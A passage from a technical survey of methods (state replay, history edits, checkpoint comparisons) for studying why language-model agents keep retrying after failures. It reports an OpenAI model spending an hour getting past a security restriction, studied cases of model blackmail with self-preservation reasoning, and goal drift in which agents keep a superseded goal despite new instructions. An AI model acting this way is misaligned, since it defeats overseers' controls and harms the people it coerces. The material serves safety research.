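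1. Save the state just after the mirror's error message arrives. The copy has to include the files, the running processes, the position of every random-number generator and the history that the model is about to receive.
2. Restore the copy in a fresh sandbox.
3. Change one thing, such as deleting the first failed install from the history, or change nothing.
4. Let the agent continue until it stops or reaches the step limit, and record whether it tries another route.
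5. Repeat the last three steps many times with the change and many times without it, then compare the two persistence rates.

Suppose the agent persists in 60 of 100 unchanged continuations and in 40 of 100 changed ones. The change then lowers the persistence rate by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. With only five continuations of each kind, the standard error would be about 31 points, too large to reliably detect an effect of this size.

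The researcher can also rebuild the state, rather than copy it, by rerunning the recorded actions from the start. Gonuguntla (2026) did this for 708 continuations of software-repair episodes in *The Replay Gap*. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99 per cent gave the same return code, the number that indicates whether a command succeeded or failed. This is good evidence that the rebuilding worked, although a command can give the same return code both times and leave different files.

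Neither method can undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox. If the agent has sent an email or published a file, the researcher needs a simulated mail server or website for the replay.

### Five things to change

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* lets a researcher intervene in five ways at a chosen step. Shah built it to explain failures, such as an agent issuing a refund it should not have. But the researcher can choose any outcome scored from 0 to 1, which could include whether the agent keeps trying.

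| Intervention | In the package example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | Draw the model's reply to the mirror's error again from the same input | How often the agent would have tried again anyway |
| Force an action | Make the agent repeat the mirror command instead of building from source | What follows from that choice |
| Replace an observation | Change the download error to a message that an administrator has blocked the site | Whether the kind of obstacle matters |
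| Edit the history | Delete the first failed install from the model's input | Whether the record of earlier attempts keeps the agent going |
| Swap the model | Let a different model make every decision from this step on | Whether the persistence depends on the model |

Resampling changes nothing except the random draw, which makes it a natural baseline for the other four.

### Swapping the model at a fixed state

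When two models run an episode from the start, a difference in their persistence is a total effect, which combines differences in how they respond to a failure with differences in the paths that led them to it. To separate these effects, the researcher can save the state each model reached and let both models continue from both states. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Model A continues | Model B continues |
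|---|---|---|
| From the state that A reached | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| From the state that B reached | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In ordinary runs, model A persists in 70 per cent of cases and model B in 25 per cent. Swapping the models at a fixed saved state changes the rate by only 5 points, while changing the path that led to the state changes it by 40. A is therefore hardly more likely than B to continue after a given failure. A's weights may still be responsible for the gap in ordinary runs, because they produced the path.

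Gonuguntla swapped two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, in this way. She interrupted each episode at 30 and 70 per cent of its length, and from each point ran one continuation with the other model and a control with the original. The software always chose the most probable token, so one might expect the controls to repeat the original run exactly.

When the larger model took over at the early point, its first action differed from the recorded one in 73.9 per cent of cases, compared with 76.7 per cent when the smaller model took over. In the controls, the first action differed in 35.2 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 5.6 per cent for the larger. Relative to the control for the model being replaced, switching to the larger model therefore added about 39 points, and switching to the smaller one added about 71. Gonuguntla attributes the smaller model's instability in the controls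 to the low-precision arithmetic her server used to run it.

An agent can pursue the same goal with a different command, so these figures do not measure persistence. The uninterrupted runs come a little closer to measuring it. In one set of 30 tasks, the larger model used all 50 steps without submitting an answer in 24 runs, and the smaller model did so in 17. The larger model may explore and check more, or the 50-step limit may suit it badly.

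A model swapped in at a fixed state still inherits the earlier model's work through the files and the history. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two by switching models in the middle of software-repair tasks. The new model always received the edited files, but it received the earlier model's history in only some runs.

The table shows how far the switched runs closed the gap in success between the weaker and stronger models. Zero means they did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 per cent means they did as well as the stronger one.

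| Switch | History passed on | History dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

The stronger models succeeded more often without the weaker models' histories, and the weaker models succeeded more often with the stronger models' histories. These results don't measure persistence, but it could depend on an inherited history in the same way, especially since *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models adopt habits of searching and checking from a history that another model wrote. So if persistence doesn't change when a researcher swaps the model, that doesn't show that the new model would have persisted on a path of its own.

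### Redrawing one step redraws every later one

Researchers can use resampling to look for the step that led an agent to persist, by redrawing each step in turn and seeing which one changes the outcome most. Shah points out a problem with this method. The agent makes every later decision again after the redrawn step, so the outcome depends on those decisions too.

In a hypothetical episode, an agent lists the files in a folder, decides to build from source, and runs the build. Listing the files has no influence on the decision, and the agent decides to build in only 30 per cent of draws and otherwise stops. If the researcher redraws the decision, persistence falls from 100 per cent in the recorded run to 30 per cent. Redrawing the file listing produces the same fall because the agent must then decide again, so the listing appears to matter as much as the decision.

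Shah's answer is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, the rule picks the decision to build. Once the agent has made that decision, redrawing the build command or any later choice no longer changes the outcome.

The result can depend on the number of continuations. If the agent had a 5 per cent chance of abandoning the plan when it ran the build, a researcher using 20 continuations would almost never detect this, and the rule would still pick the earlier decision. With 1,000 continuations, the small effect would be clear, and the rule would pick the build command. The researcher could avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect must be to count.

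An agent that continues after ten failures could have stopped at any of them. A rule that picks the last step where the agent could have stopped will pick the tenth failure if stopping was still possible there, but that failure may not explain why the agent was still going. For long episodes, reporting the persistence rate at every failure is more informative than naming one step.

The rule also applies to only one step at a time, so it can't divide credit among steps that produce an outcome only in combination. Shah divides this credit by estimating Shapley values, keeping some steps at their recorded actions and redrawing the others.

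Shah tested the estimates on an artificial three-step process in which the bad outcome occurs only if two particular steps both go wrong. Let q be the probability that each of these two steps goes wrong when the tool redraws it. Keeping both recorded errors makes the bad outcome certain, while redrawing both steps gives it probability q², so the estimates for the steps should sum to 1 − q². In the test this total was 0.91, which implies that q was 0.3 and that the estimate for each of the two steps should be 0.455. The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one, and their sum before rounding was 0.909.

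Adding up the effects of redrawing single steps would have overstated the total. If the two steps are independent, redrawing the earlier one also redraws the later one and lowers the probability of the bad outcome by 0.91. Redrawing only the later one lowers it by 0.70. The two effects sum to 1.61, although a probability can fall by at most 1.

In another artificial process, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the middle of three steps as the one that decided the outcome. These tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold. Shah validated the method only on such synthetic cases and reports no results for swapping the model, so the method's accuracy on real agents is unknown.

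### Identical snapshots that ran differently

Every result from a replay depends on the restored agent being in the same situation as the original. Researchers often check this by computing a hash of the saved state, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tests whether states with identical hashes lead to identical runs.

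One experiment used a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, in 5 per cent of calls in one condition and 20 per cent in the other. A fixed script, rather than a language model, chose every action and retried failed calls. The researchers saved 24 states, restored each one five times and compared the copies with one another and with how the live run continued.

The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

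The cause was the random-number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The environment used the next number in the sequence to decide whether a tool call failed. By the time Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the live run had used part of the sequence. The snapshot did not record how much, so the restored copies all started again from the beginning. They had the same failures as each other, but different ones from the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by rerunning the recorded actions also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

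Comparing copies only with one another can't reveal a fault they all share, and a hash can't reveal something the snapshot leaves out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 single-field changes to saved states, and their check detected all of them, but it could not detect that the position was missing from the snapshot.

The final grade never differed between the live and restored runs, because the script kept retrying until its calls worked. Measuring only success would therefore have made the replay look perfect. Differences in tool failures matter more in a study of persistence, because the agent can retry or stop after each failure. If the restored agent meets three failures where the original met one, it may look more persistent only because it had more chances to retry. No one has yet measured how much this would change the behaviour of an agent that uses a language model.

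Restoring can also fail without warning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents, the program kept using a version it held in memory and reported no error. They had to clear the memory before the restored files had any effect.

### Exact and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who uses replay should publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed. The aspects of the runs that must agree depend on the claim being made.

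A claim about one particular run requires exact replay. Suppose a researcher claims that an agent would have stopped during a run if one sentence had been missing from its input. Without that edit, the restored run must repeat the original action for action when given the same random draws. Otherwise, a different draw may have caused the stop. Researchers can check for exact replay by holding the random draws the same and measuring the share of states from which an unedited restored run matches either the live run or a run rebuilt from the recorded actions.

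A claim about a rate, such as that deleting the sentence lowers persistence from 60 to 40 per cent, requires only distributional replay. This means that restored agents must persist as often as live ones would have, though single runs may differ. To check this, the researcher runs restored and live agents repeatedly and tests whether their persistence rates, on a named measure, differ by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

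The second kind of certificate can be expensive because each live episode continues only once, so the researcher has to compare live and restored runs across many saved states. Suppose that each state supplies one run of each kind, the runs are independent and the persistence rate is about 60 per cent. Even if the observed rates are equal, the researcher needs about 520 states to show with a 90 per cent confidence interval that the two rates lie within five percentage points of each other.

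When a model runs on another company's servers, researchers may have to rely on rates over repeated runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four repeats they could compare gave the same reply. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave the same reply. Four comparisons are very few, but Gonuguntla's control runs also diverged. Even when the smaller model always took the most probable token, more than 90 per cent of its control runs eventually departed from the original.

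In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 failed attempts at web tasks by three systems of cooperating agents, then tested how often the same failure recurred. It recurred in 67.97 per cent of runs when they ran the systems again from the start, and in 80.78 per cent when they replayed the recorded results of model and tool calls up to a chosen point and let the system run freely from there.

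Holding the early part of the run fixed helped, but about one continuation in five still went differently. The restoration was not necessarily faulty, because Luan and colleagues kept only episodes that had failed. Some of those would have succeeded with different random draws, so even a perfect restoration would not reproduce every failure.

### How strict the comparison should be

A certificate also depends on what the researcher compares. Liu and Lu (2026) examined this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using 71 failed AppWorld episodes from an archive. They reran the recorded code in fresh copies of the environment, without a live model. One version set the random seed once at the start, and the other reset it before every interaction.

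| What had to match the original | Seed set once | Seed reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the seed let 26 more episodes pass the strictest comparison, but only 4 more when the comparison ignored printed output. Most of the episodes that failed only the strictest comparison differed in the text of login tokens, the strings that prove to an app that a user has logged in. The recorded code usually ran the same way despite these differences. However, a live model would have received the changed text as input and might have responded to it, so ignoring such differences would be unsafe in a study of agents.

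Even the strictest comparison missed a difference between the two versions. One episode passed it in both, and the database tables were identical at the end. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out of the current session and tried to use a token from earlier in the episode. The old token still worked in the first version, but the app refused it in the second. Repeated logins had produced 20 different tokens in the first version but the same token every time in the second, so logging out there also cancelled the old token.

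An agent that continued from these two states could meet an obstacle in one and none in the other, and a researcher might mistake the result for a difference in persistence. Liu and Lu demonstrated this in a single episode on an old version of AppWorld, so it is unclear how common the problem is. A sensible precaution is to compare what has already happened and also test a few actions the agent is likely to take next.

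### A placebo for the lucky second try

An edit can look effective because the agent would have done better on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by giving every edit a placebo. Their benchmark tests how well language models diagnose failures in a simulated retailer's back office. The model under test reads a failed episode and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's own original action. If aₜ is the original action at step t and a′ the replacement, the score is

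repair(t, a′) = (success rate after a′) − (success rate after aₜ).

Both rates come from new continuations, so the subtraction removes any success that comes from the restart or from fresh draws.

Canale and Soulis measured how large the error would be without the placebo. They picked a random step in each of 62 failed episodes and replayed the agent's own action, which corrects nothing. The agents then succeeded in 27.7 per cent of continuations. Subtracting the placebo brought the score to −0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero.

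The placebo has to start from the same step as the edit. Before the main experiment, Canale and Soulis restarted the same 62 episodes at the first action the agent could not undo, and only 3.5 per cent of those continuations succeeded. A researcher who used that figure as the baseline for edits at other steps would have credited the edits with many successes that were due to chance.

In one episode, an agent handling a late delivery issued several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models tested chose to rewrite the email at step 43. With the rewritten email, all five continuations succeeded for seven of these models, and four of five succeeded for the other two. With the placebo, which kept the original email, one of five succeeded. Another model changed the amount of the last refund at step 42. All five continuations then failed, whereas three of five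 succeeded with the original refund. This edit probably did harm, but without the placebo it would have appeared to make no difference.

The benchmark measures success in one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 episodes came from the same agent, so the 27.7 per cent should not serve as a general estimate of luck. Luan and colleagues found that plain reruns from the start repaired only 6.90 per cent of their failures within three attempts. The rate depends on the tasks and the agent, so each study has to measure its own.

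A study of persistence needs a placebo for the same reason. Researchers tend to replay episodes in which an agent was unusually persistent, and some of those episodes ran long by chance. In the package example, the agent persisted in the recorded run. In replays, it persisted in 60 per cent of continuations from the unedited history and in 40 per cent after the researcher deleted the first failure, so the deletion lowered persistence by 20 percentage points. Comparing the edited continuations with the recorded run alone would suggest a drop of 60 points, 40 of which are due to chance.

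### OpenAI's replays

OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying episodes of its long-running model. The company cautioned that the replays were "not guaranteed" to repeat the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

Repeated runs without the new safeguards would show how often the misbehaviour recurs by chance, and a certificate would show how closely the reconstructed environments match the originals. OpenAI reports neither. It says that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. But we can't tell how hard the test was without knowing how often the model attempted seriously misaligned actions in the replays.

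Replay could also help explain why the model spent an hour getting past a security restriction while earlier models gave up. A researcher could restore the state from when the restriction first blocked the upload, replace the public website with a simulated one, and let the new model and an earlier one each continue many times in the same scaffold. If both kept trying, the scaffold or the steps leading up to the block would explain the persistence better than the new model's disposition.

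Starting the replay later could help separate skill from inclination. Suppose the researcher restores the state just after the new model found the weakness and gives it to the earlier model. If the earlier model goes ahead with the upload, it may have given up in its own runs only because it could not find the weakness. But it might also have continued because of the hour of failed attempts in the history it inherited.

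## Changing the history the model sees

In the replay of the package example, deleting the first failed install from the history lowered the persistence rate by 20 points. But a deletion removes evidence of a failure and an example of the agent trying something, and shortens the history at the same time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four edits that are more specific: repairing past errors, attributing the same text to another speaker, substituting inert or idealised text of the same length, and inserting an event that never happened.

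In each case, only the history changes, so the difference in persistence rates is a controlled direct effect of the history. Estimating this effect requires a saved state with a good replay certificate.

Suppose the agent in the package example misspelt the package's name in its first command, the network blocks every download, and the researcher saves the run just after the mirror's error arrives.

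| Edit | In the package example | What a change in persistence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct the spelling and show the download error that the correct command would have produced | The agent's own mistake affected its willingness to go on |
| Change the speaker | Present the same commands and errors as a log left by another agent | The model treats its own attempts differently from other agents' |
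| Substitute inert text | Replace the first failed install with a folder listing of equal length | The content of the earlier failure matters, apart from the length of the history |
| Insert an event | Add a failed download from a second mirror that the agent never tried | The model responds to the number of failures |

If the inserted failure lowers persistence, the model may be treating each failure as evidence that downloads will not work. If it raises persistence, the model may be continuing a pattern of failure followed by another attempt. The researcher should also count repetition and rerouting separately, since an edit could increase one and reduce the other, leaving the total unchanged.

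The latest error, the standing instructions and the weights become more likely explanations if none of the edits changes the rate and the researcher ran enough continuations to detect a small effect.

### Repairing past errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that needs no environment. The model receives a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. On every turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

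Accuracy fell as the runs grew longer. The history might have become too long for the models to handle, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100:

effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history

effect of errors = accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history − accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors.

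Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Making a model larger reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors.

In Qwen3 models that reason before answering, by contrast, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement training may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever text they are given. But the software that assembles the history also omits the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened the influence of those turns. The experiment does not separate the effect of the software from that of the trained weights, although removing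 earlier turns also reduced the influence of past errors in models that answer directly.

The task measures mistakes, not persistence. Nobody told the models that their earlier answers were wrong, so they had no failure to respond to. Errors in the history could still make an agent look more persistent by causing further mistakes, which would give it more chances to retry.

### The same words from another speaker

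The software that prepares a model's input labels each message as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge a wrong claim differently under different labels. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model did not correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also added an identical copy of the claim as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the claim.

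Qwen2.5-72B rejected false arithmetic claims in 16.7 per cent of cases when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70.0 per cent when a copy appeared in memory. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and subject, usually with 30 tasks each. In ten of them, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, and the most effective label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already rejected at least two thirds of the claims without an outside label.

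The relabelled conditions contained the claim twice because the original stayed in place. As a control, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points, which is consistent with chance. With Qwen2.5-72B, setting the copy apart from the surrounding text with neutral tags raised the rate to 40.0 per cent, and presenting it as system memory raised it by another 30 points.

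The models' final answers barely changed, though. The models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the label mainly affected whether they mentioned it. A study of persistence should therefore record what the agent does next as well as what it writes about its earlier attempts, because an agent could call the mirror command a mistake and then run it again.

The effect of a change of speaker on persistence is hard to predict. A model that reads the failed installs as another agent's work might criticise them and look for a better route, or it might accept them as a reliable report that downloads don't work, and stop. The model's instructions could determine which it does. In a test on tasks that the models had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim in about 83 per cent of cases when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3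 per cent when it came from outside. Telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the second figure to 70 per cent.

### Equal length, different content

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, used substitute text to investigate why agents depart from their goals. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions, but to pursue profit first as a temporary step. Once the fund reached a target, the agent was supposed to return to the original goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

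Goal drift of this kind is not persistence as defined here, because nothing has failed. It is closer to refusal to stop, since the agent continues a course of action after the reason for it has ended. Longer profit phases produced more drift, though the models differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64. The agents were also more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy more of them.

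To test whether the length of the history caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. They also added news and messages that pushed the agent toward profit, as they had in one version of the original experiment. Drift was much lower than with the real history on all but one of the measures, so length alone explains little of it. But the filler matched the number of tokens and not the number of turns, so it removed the back-and-forth form of the conversation as well as the content of the agent's earlier behaviour.

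In their next test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. The more of these random replies the history contained, the more the agents drifted. They take this as evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, much as Gumaan's small models copied failed calls. They consider the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The measure is also a problem, because an agent that copies the random strings cannot call its trading tools and so receives the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

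Experimenters can also replace the real history with an idealised one. *The Memory Curse* (2026) studies repeated social dilemmas, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that replacing all but two of the 80 rounds in one model's history with invented cooperative ones raised its cooperation rate from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent. The effect was smaller in weaker models.

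The weights did not change, so the history can almost completely determine what a model does. The model may have been copying the history, but a record of cooperation is also evidence that the other player will cooperate again, which gives the model a good reason to cooperate too. A persistence study would face the same problem if it replaced a record of failed retries with a record of successful ones. The agent might try again because the history contained many retries, or because those retries had worked. Adding a version with inert text in place of the record would show how much of the change came from removing the old record and how much from supplying the new one.

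### Taking over another agent's history

Arike and colleagues also had each of two models continue from the other's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs where the goal changed, but it bought some when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the models remained whichever history they received.

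*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) built on this test with newer models. The agents' assigned goal was now profit, and messages about environmental harm pressured them to abandon it. When the newer models started from the beginning, they all kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more steps.

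Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, then for ten more after it should have switched. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps.

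A model that resisted drift in its own runs could therefore still drift after inheriting a drifting history from another model. But all the models in the first test inherited the same GPT-4o mini run. Ten random seeds show how much the continuations varied, but not whether the models would have ranked in the same order after inheriting a different run. Drift also depended on the environment. In a simulation where agents prioritized a queue of emergency patients, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent under pressure.

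An agent can also continue the behaviour in its own history after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. In a separate test where system and user instructions contradicted each other, Qwen3-235B followed the system instructions more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, so its persistence was not due to a general tendency to ignore system prompts.

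The takeover experiments changed more than the history, because the new model also inherited GPT-4o mini's stocks. Menon and colleagues measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money.

Suppose a model inherits 100 dollars in the wrong stocks and receives 10 new dollars each quarter. If it invests all the new money correctly but keeps the old stocks, and prices do not change, its drift score after ten quarters is still 0.5. Several models did much the same in the 32-step test, putting new money into the right stocks without selling the old ones. The researchers reasonably count this as drift, because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But the score combines the influence of the earlier messages with the model's failure to undo their consequences. Giving a model the stocks without the messages,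 as Ganz and colleagues did with edited files, would help separate the two.

### Lessons from earlier tasks

An agent with long-term memory can also see text from previous tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that store their past runs and write general rules based on them. A wrong rule can cause errors even after it is deleted, because the agent may have stored a run that the rule influenced, and a later rule based on that run repeats the mistake. The researchers call this error reproduction. In their remedy, "Anti-Persistence", the agent discards each rule after using it and keeps only the runs. The name refers to discarding the rules and is unrelated to how readily an agent gives up.

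In a direct test of inserted rules, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 tasks in AppWorld. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23 per cent of the tasks without rules, 40 per cent with the correct rules and 20 per cent with the incorrect ones. The difference between incorrect rules and no rules is about one task in 30, so the experiment gives much better evidence that correct rules help than that incorrect rules hurt.

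In another comparison, agents could use newly written rules in every version, but only one version kept those rules for later tasks. Discarding them raised success rates for both models on both benchmarks. The gain was 28.0 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Keeping the rules was therefore harmful overall, but this alone does not show that old mistakes were causing new ones.

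The evidence for that step is observational. The researchers flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, new rules were flagged more often if they came from runs that had used a flagged rule, by as much as 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would lower the success rate of both those rules and the new ones based on them. An experiment could test the link by giving two copies of an agent the same memory except for one rule, correct in one copy and incorrect in the other, and tracking the rules that each copy writes.

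Suppose an earlier task left the package agent with the rule "if a download fails, build from source". Deleting the rule might not change what the agent does, because its memory could still contain several runs in which it built from source. A researcher who found no change might wrongly conclude that the behaviour came from the weights. To test this properly, the researcher would also have to remove the runs that the rule had influenced.

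### Stated reasons and actual causes

The history includes the model's explanations for its own actions. Before building from source, the package agent might write, "The user needs these tests, so I should not give up." The agent might have made the attempt without writing this sentence, so the sentence may not be the reason for it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) tests sentences of this kind in a scenario where a model may decide to blackmail someone. The method replaces a sentence in the model's reasoning by generating that part of the text again, repeating if necessary until the same idea no longer comes back. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove in all four models tested, taking about one to four rounds.

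Removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that chose blackmail half the time, a divergence of 0.003 (using natural logarithms) would mean a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more influence. Simple resampling, without repeated removal, had given every kind of sentence similar scores, perhaps because a removed idea could return later in the reasoning.

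An agent's stated reason for going on may therefore not be what keeps it going. But the experiment does not rule out a disposition toward self-preservation, because the weights might produce both the statement and the blackmail. Removing the statement would then leave the cause in place. Similarly, if the package agent persists just as often without its sentence about the user's needs, the sentence was not needed for persistence, but its weights may still dispose it to finish what users ask for.

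### A repaired history in a damaged environment

Every edit in the package table is consistent with the environment, because a failed download or a folder listing would leave no important trace on the disk. Changing the history to show that the first install succeeded would create a conflict, because the package would still be missing. The agent would soon hit an import error that contradicted its record, and might reinstall the package or check whether someone had removed it. Researchers would learn from either response how the agent handles a contradiction, but little about how it would have behaved if the install had worked.

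Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that no real run could pair a repaired history with a state damaged by the original error. To estimate the error's total effect, the researcher has to go back to a point before it happened, or repair the history and the environment together.

This also limits how far anyone can divide the effect between the two. Let Y(h, e) be the persistence rate, with 1 for a damaged history or environment and 0 for a clean one. The total effect of the error can be written as

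Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the part due to the history, and the second is the part due to the environment. Both contain Y(0, 1), the outcome with a clean history in a damaged environment. Changing the history last instead of first would require Y(1, 0), the outcome with a damaged history in a clean environment. If neither combination can occur, the division has no clear meaning for real runs, even though software can calculate it.

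Some combinations of history and project state that look mismatched do occur. An agent, like a programmer, can inherit a damaged project without any record of how the damage happened. The benchmark *ChainSWE* (2026) creates this kind of situation by giving agents a sequence of bugs to fix in the same software project. In the ordinary version, each new task starts from the files left by the agent's earlier fixes. In the comparison, the benchmark restores the project and applies correct versions of the earlier fixes before each new task.

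Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when they started from the corrected project and 36.5 per cent when they started from their own earlier work. They attribute 48 per cent of the later failures to the inherited state. Letting the agent see the history of its earlier fixes improved success only slightly, so the state of the files mattered much more than access to that history in this benchmark. Some of the later failures were unavoidable because the tests checked requirements that no agent could have inferred from the earlier bug descriptions.

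*ChainSWE* measures success, but a damaged project could also make an agent look persistent, because each leftover fault can cause another failure and so another opportunity to retry. Someone who edited only the history of such a run might find little effect and attribute the persistence to the model's weights, when the faults in the files had kept causing the retries.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that would compare most of these edits at the same saved states, but they have not run it. Its eight versions of the history include the agent's untouched messages, the same messages with errors repaired, filler text of equal length, another agent's real errors, and identical errors attributed either to the agent or to a predecessor. With 288 saved states and three runs of each version, they expect to detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points in success rate. The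 experiment would test persistence if it also recorded whether the agent tries again after each failure.

The design allows changes only to the agent's own messages, not the tools' outputs. This keeps the recorded results consistent with the files, but it can make the history inconsistent with itself. In the package example, an error about the misspelt name would still follow the corrected install command.

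## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained checkpoints

If the package agent still retries no matter how a researcher changes its history, the tendency may lie in its weights. Researchers can't change the data a finished model was trained on, so they compare checkpoints from different stages to find which part of the training produced the tendency.

### A family with every stage released

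Many developers release only a final model, or a base model and a final one, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data for *Olmo 3* (2025). It used one seven-billion-parameter base model to train a Think line for long explicit reasoning, an Instruct line for short replies, and an RL-Zero line that went straight to reinforcement training without demonstrations.

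The Think line went through three training stages after the base model. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce demonstrations. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The third was reinforcement training.

| Comparison within Olmo 3 | What a rise in persistence would suggest |
|---|---|
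| Early pretraining checkpoint to base | Texts added late in pretraining encouraged it |
| Base to Think-SFT | Demonstrations showed agents trying again |
| Think-SFT to Think-DPO | The preferred replies were the more persistent ones |
| Think-DPO to final Think | Rewards for outcomes encouraged it |
| Base to RL-Zero | Rewards strengthened something the base model already did, or produced it |

If the base checkpoint is already as persistent as the final one, the likely source is pretraining text.

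*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what later training changes inside models, lists two more model families with a released checkpoint for each training stage, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5. Reinforcement training comes after DPO in OLMo 2 but before it in Apertus 1.5. If persistence rose with reinforcement training in both families, the order of the stages would be less likely to explain the rise.

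Researchers can measure the total effect of each training stage by running every checkpoint in the same scaffold. To measure the direct effect, they also give every checkpoint the same saved histories, each ending in a failure, and sample the next output many times. Gumaan planted the same mistakes for all his small models. Larger models make fewer but harder mistakes, so using each model's own would have mixed differences in difficulty with differences in reaction. He did not compare training stages, but anyone could apply his method to Olmo 3 with little compute.

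### Making the checkpoints comparable

Chat models learn a fixed format with special markers around each message, and a base checkpoint may have seen little or none of it. These invented rates show how often an agent tries again after the failed download:

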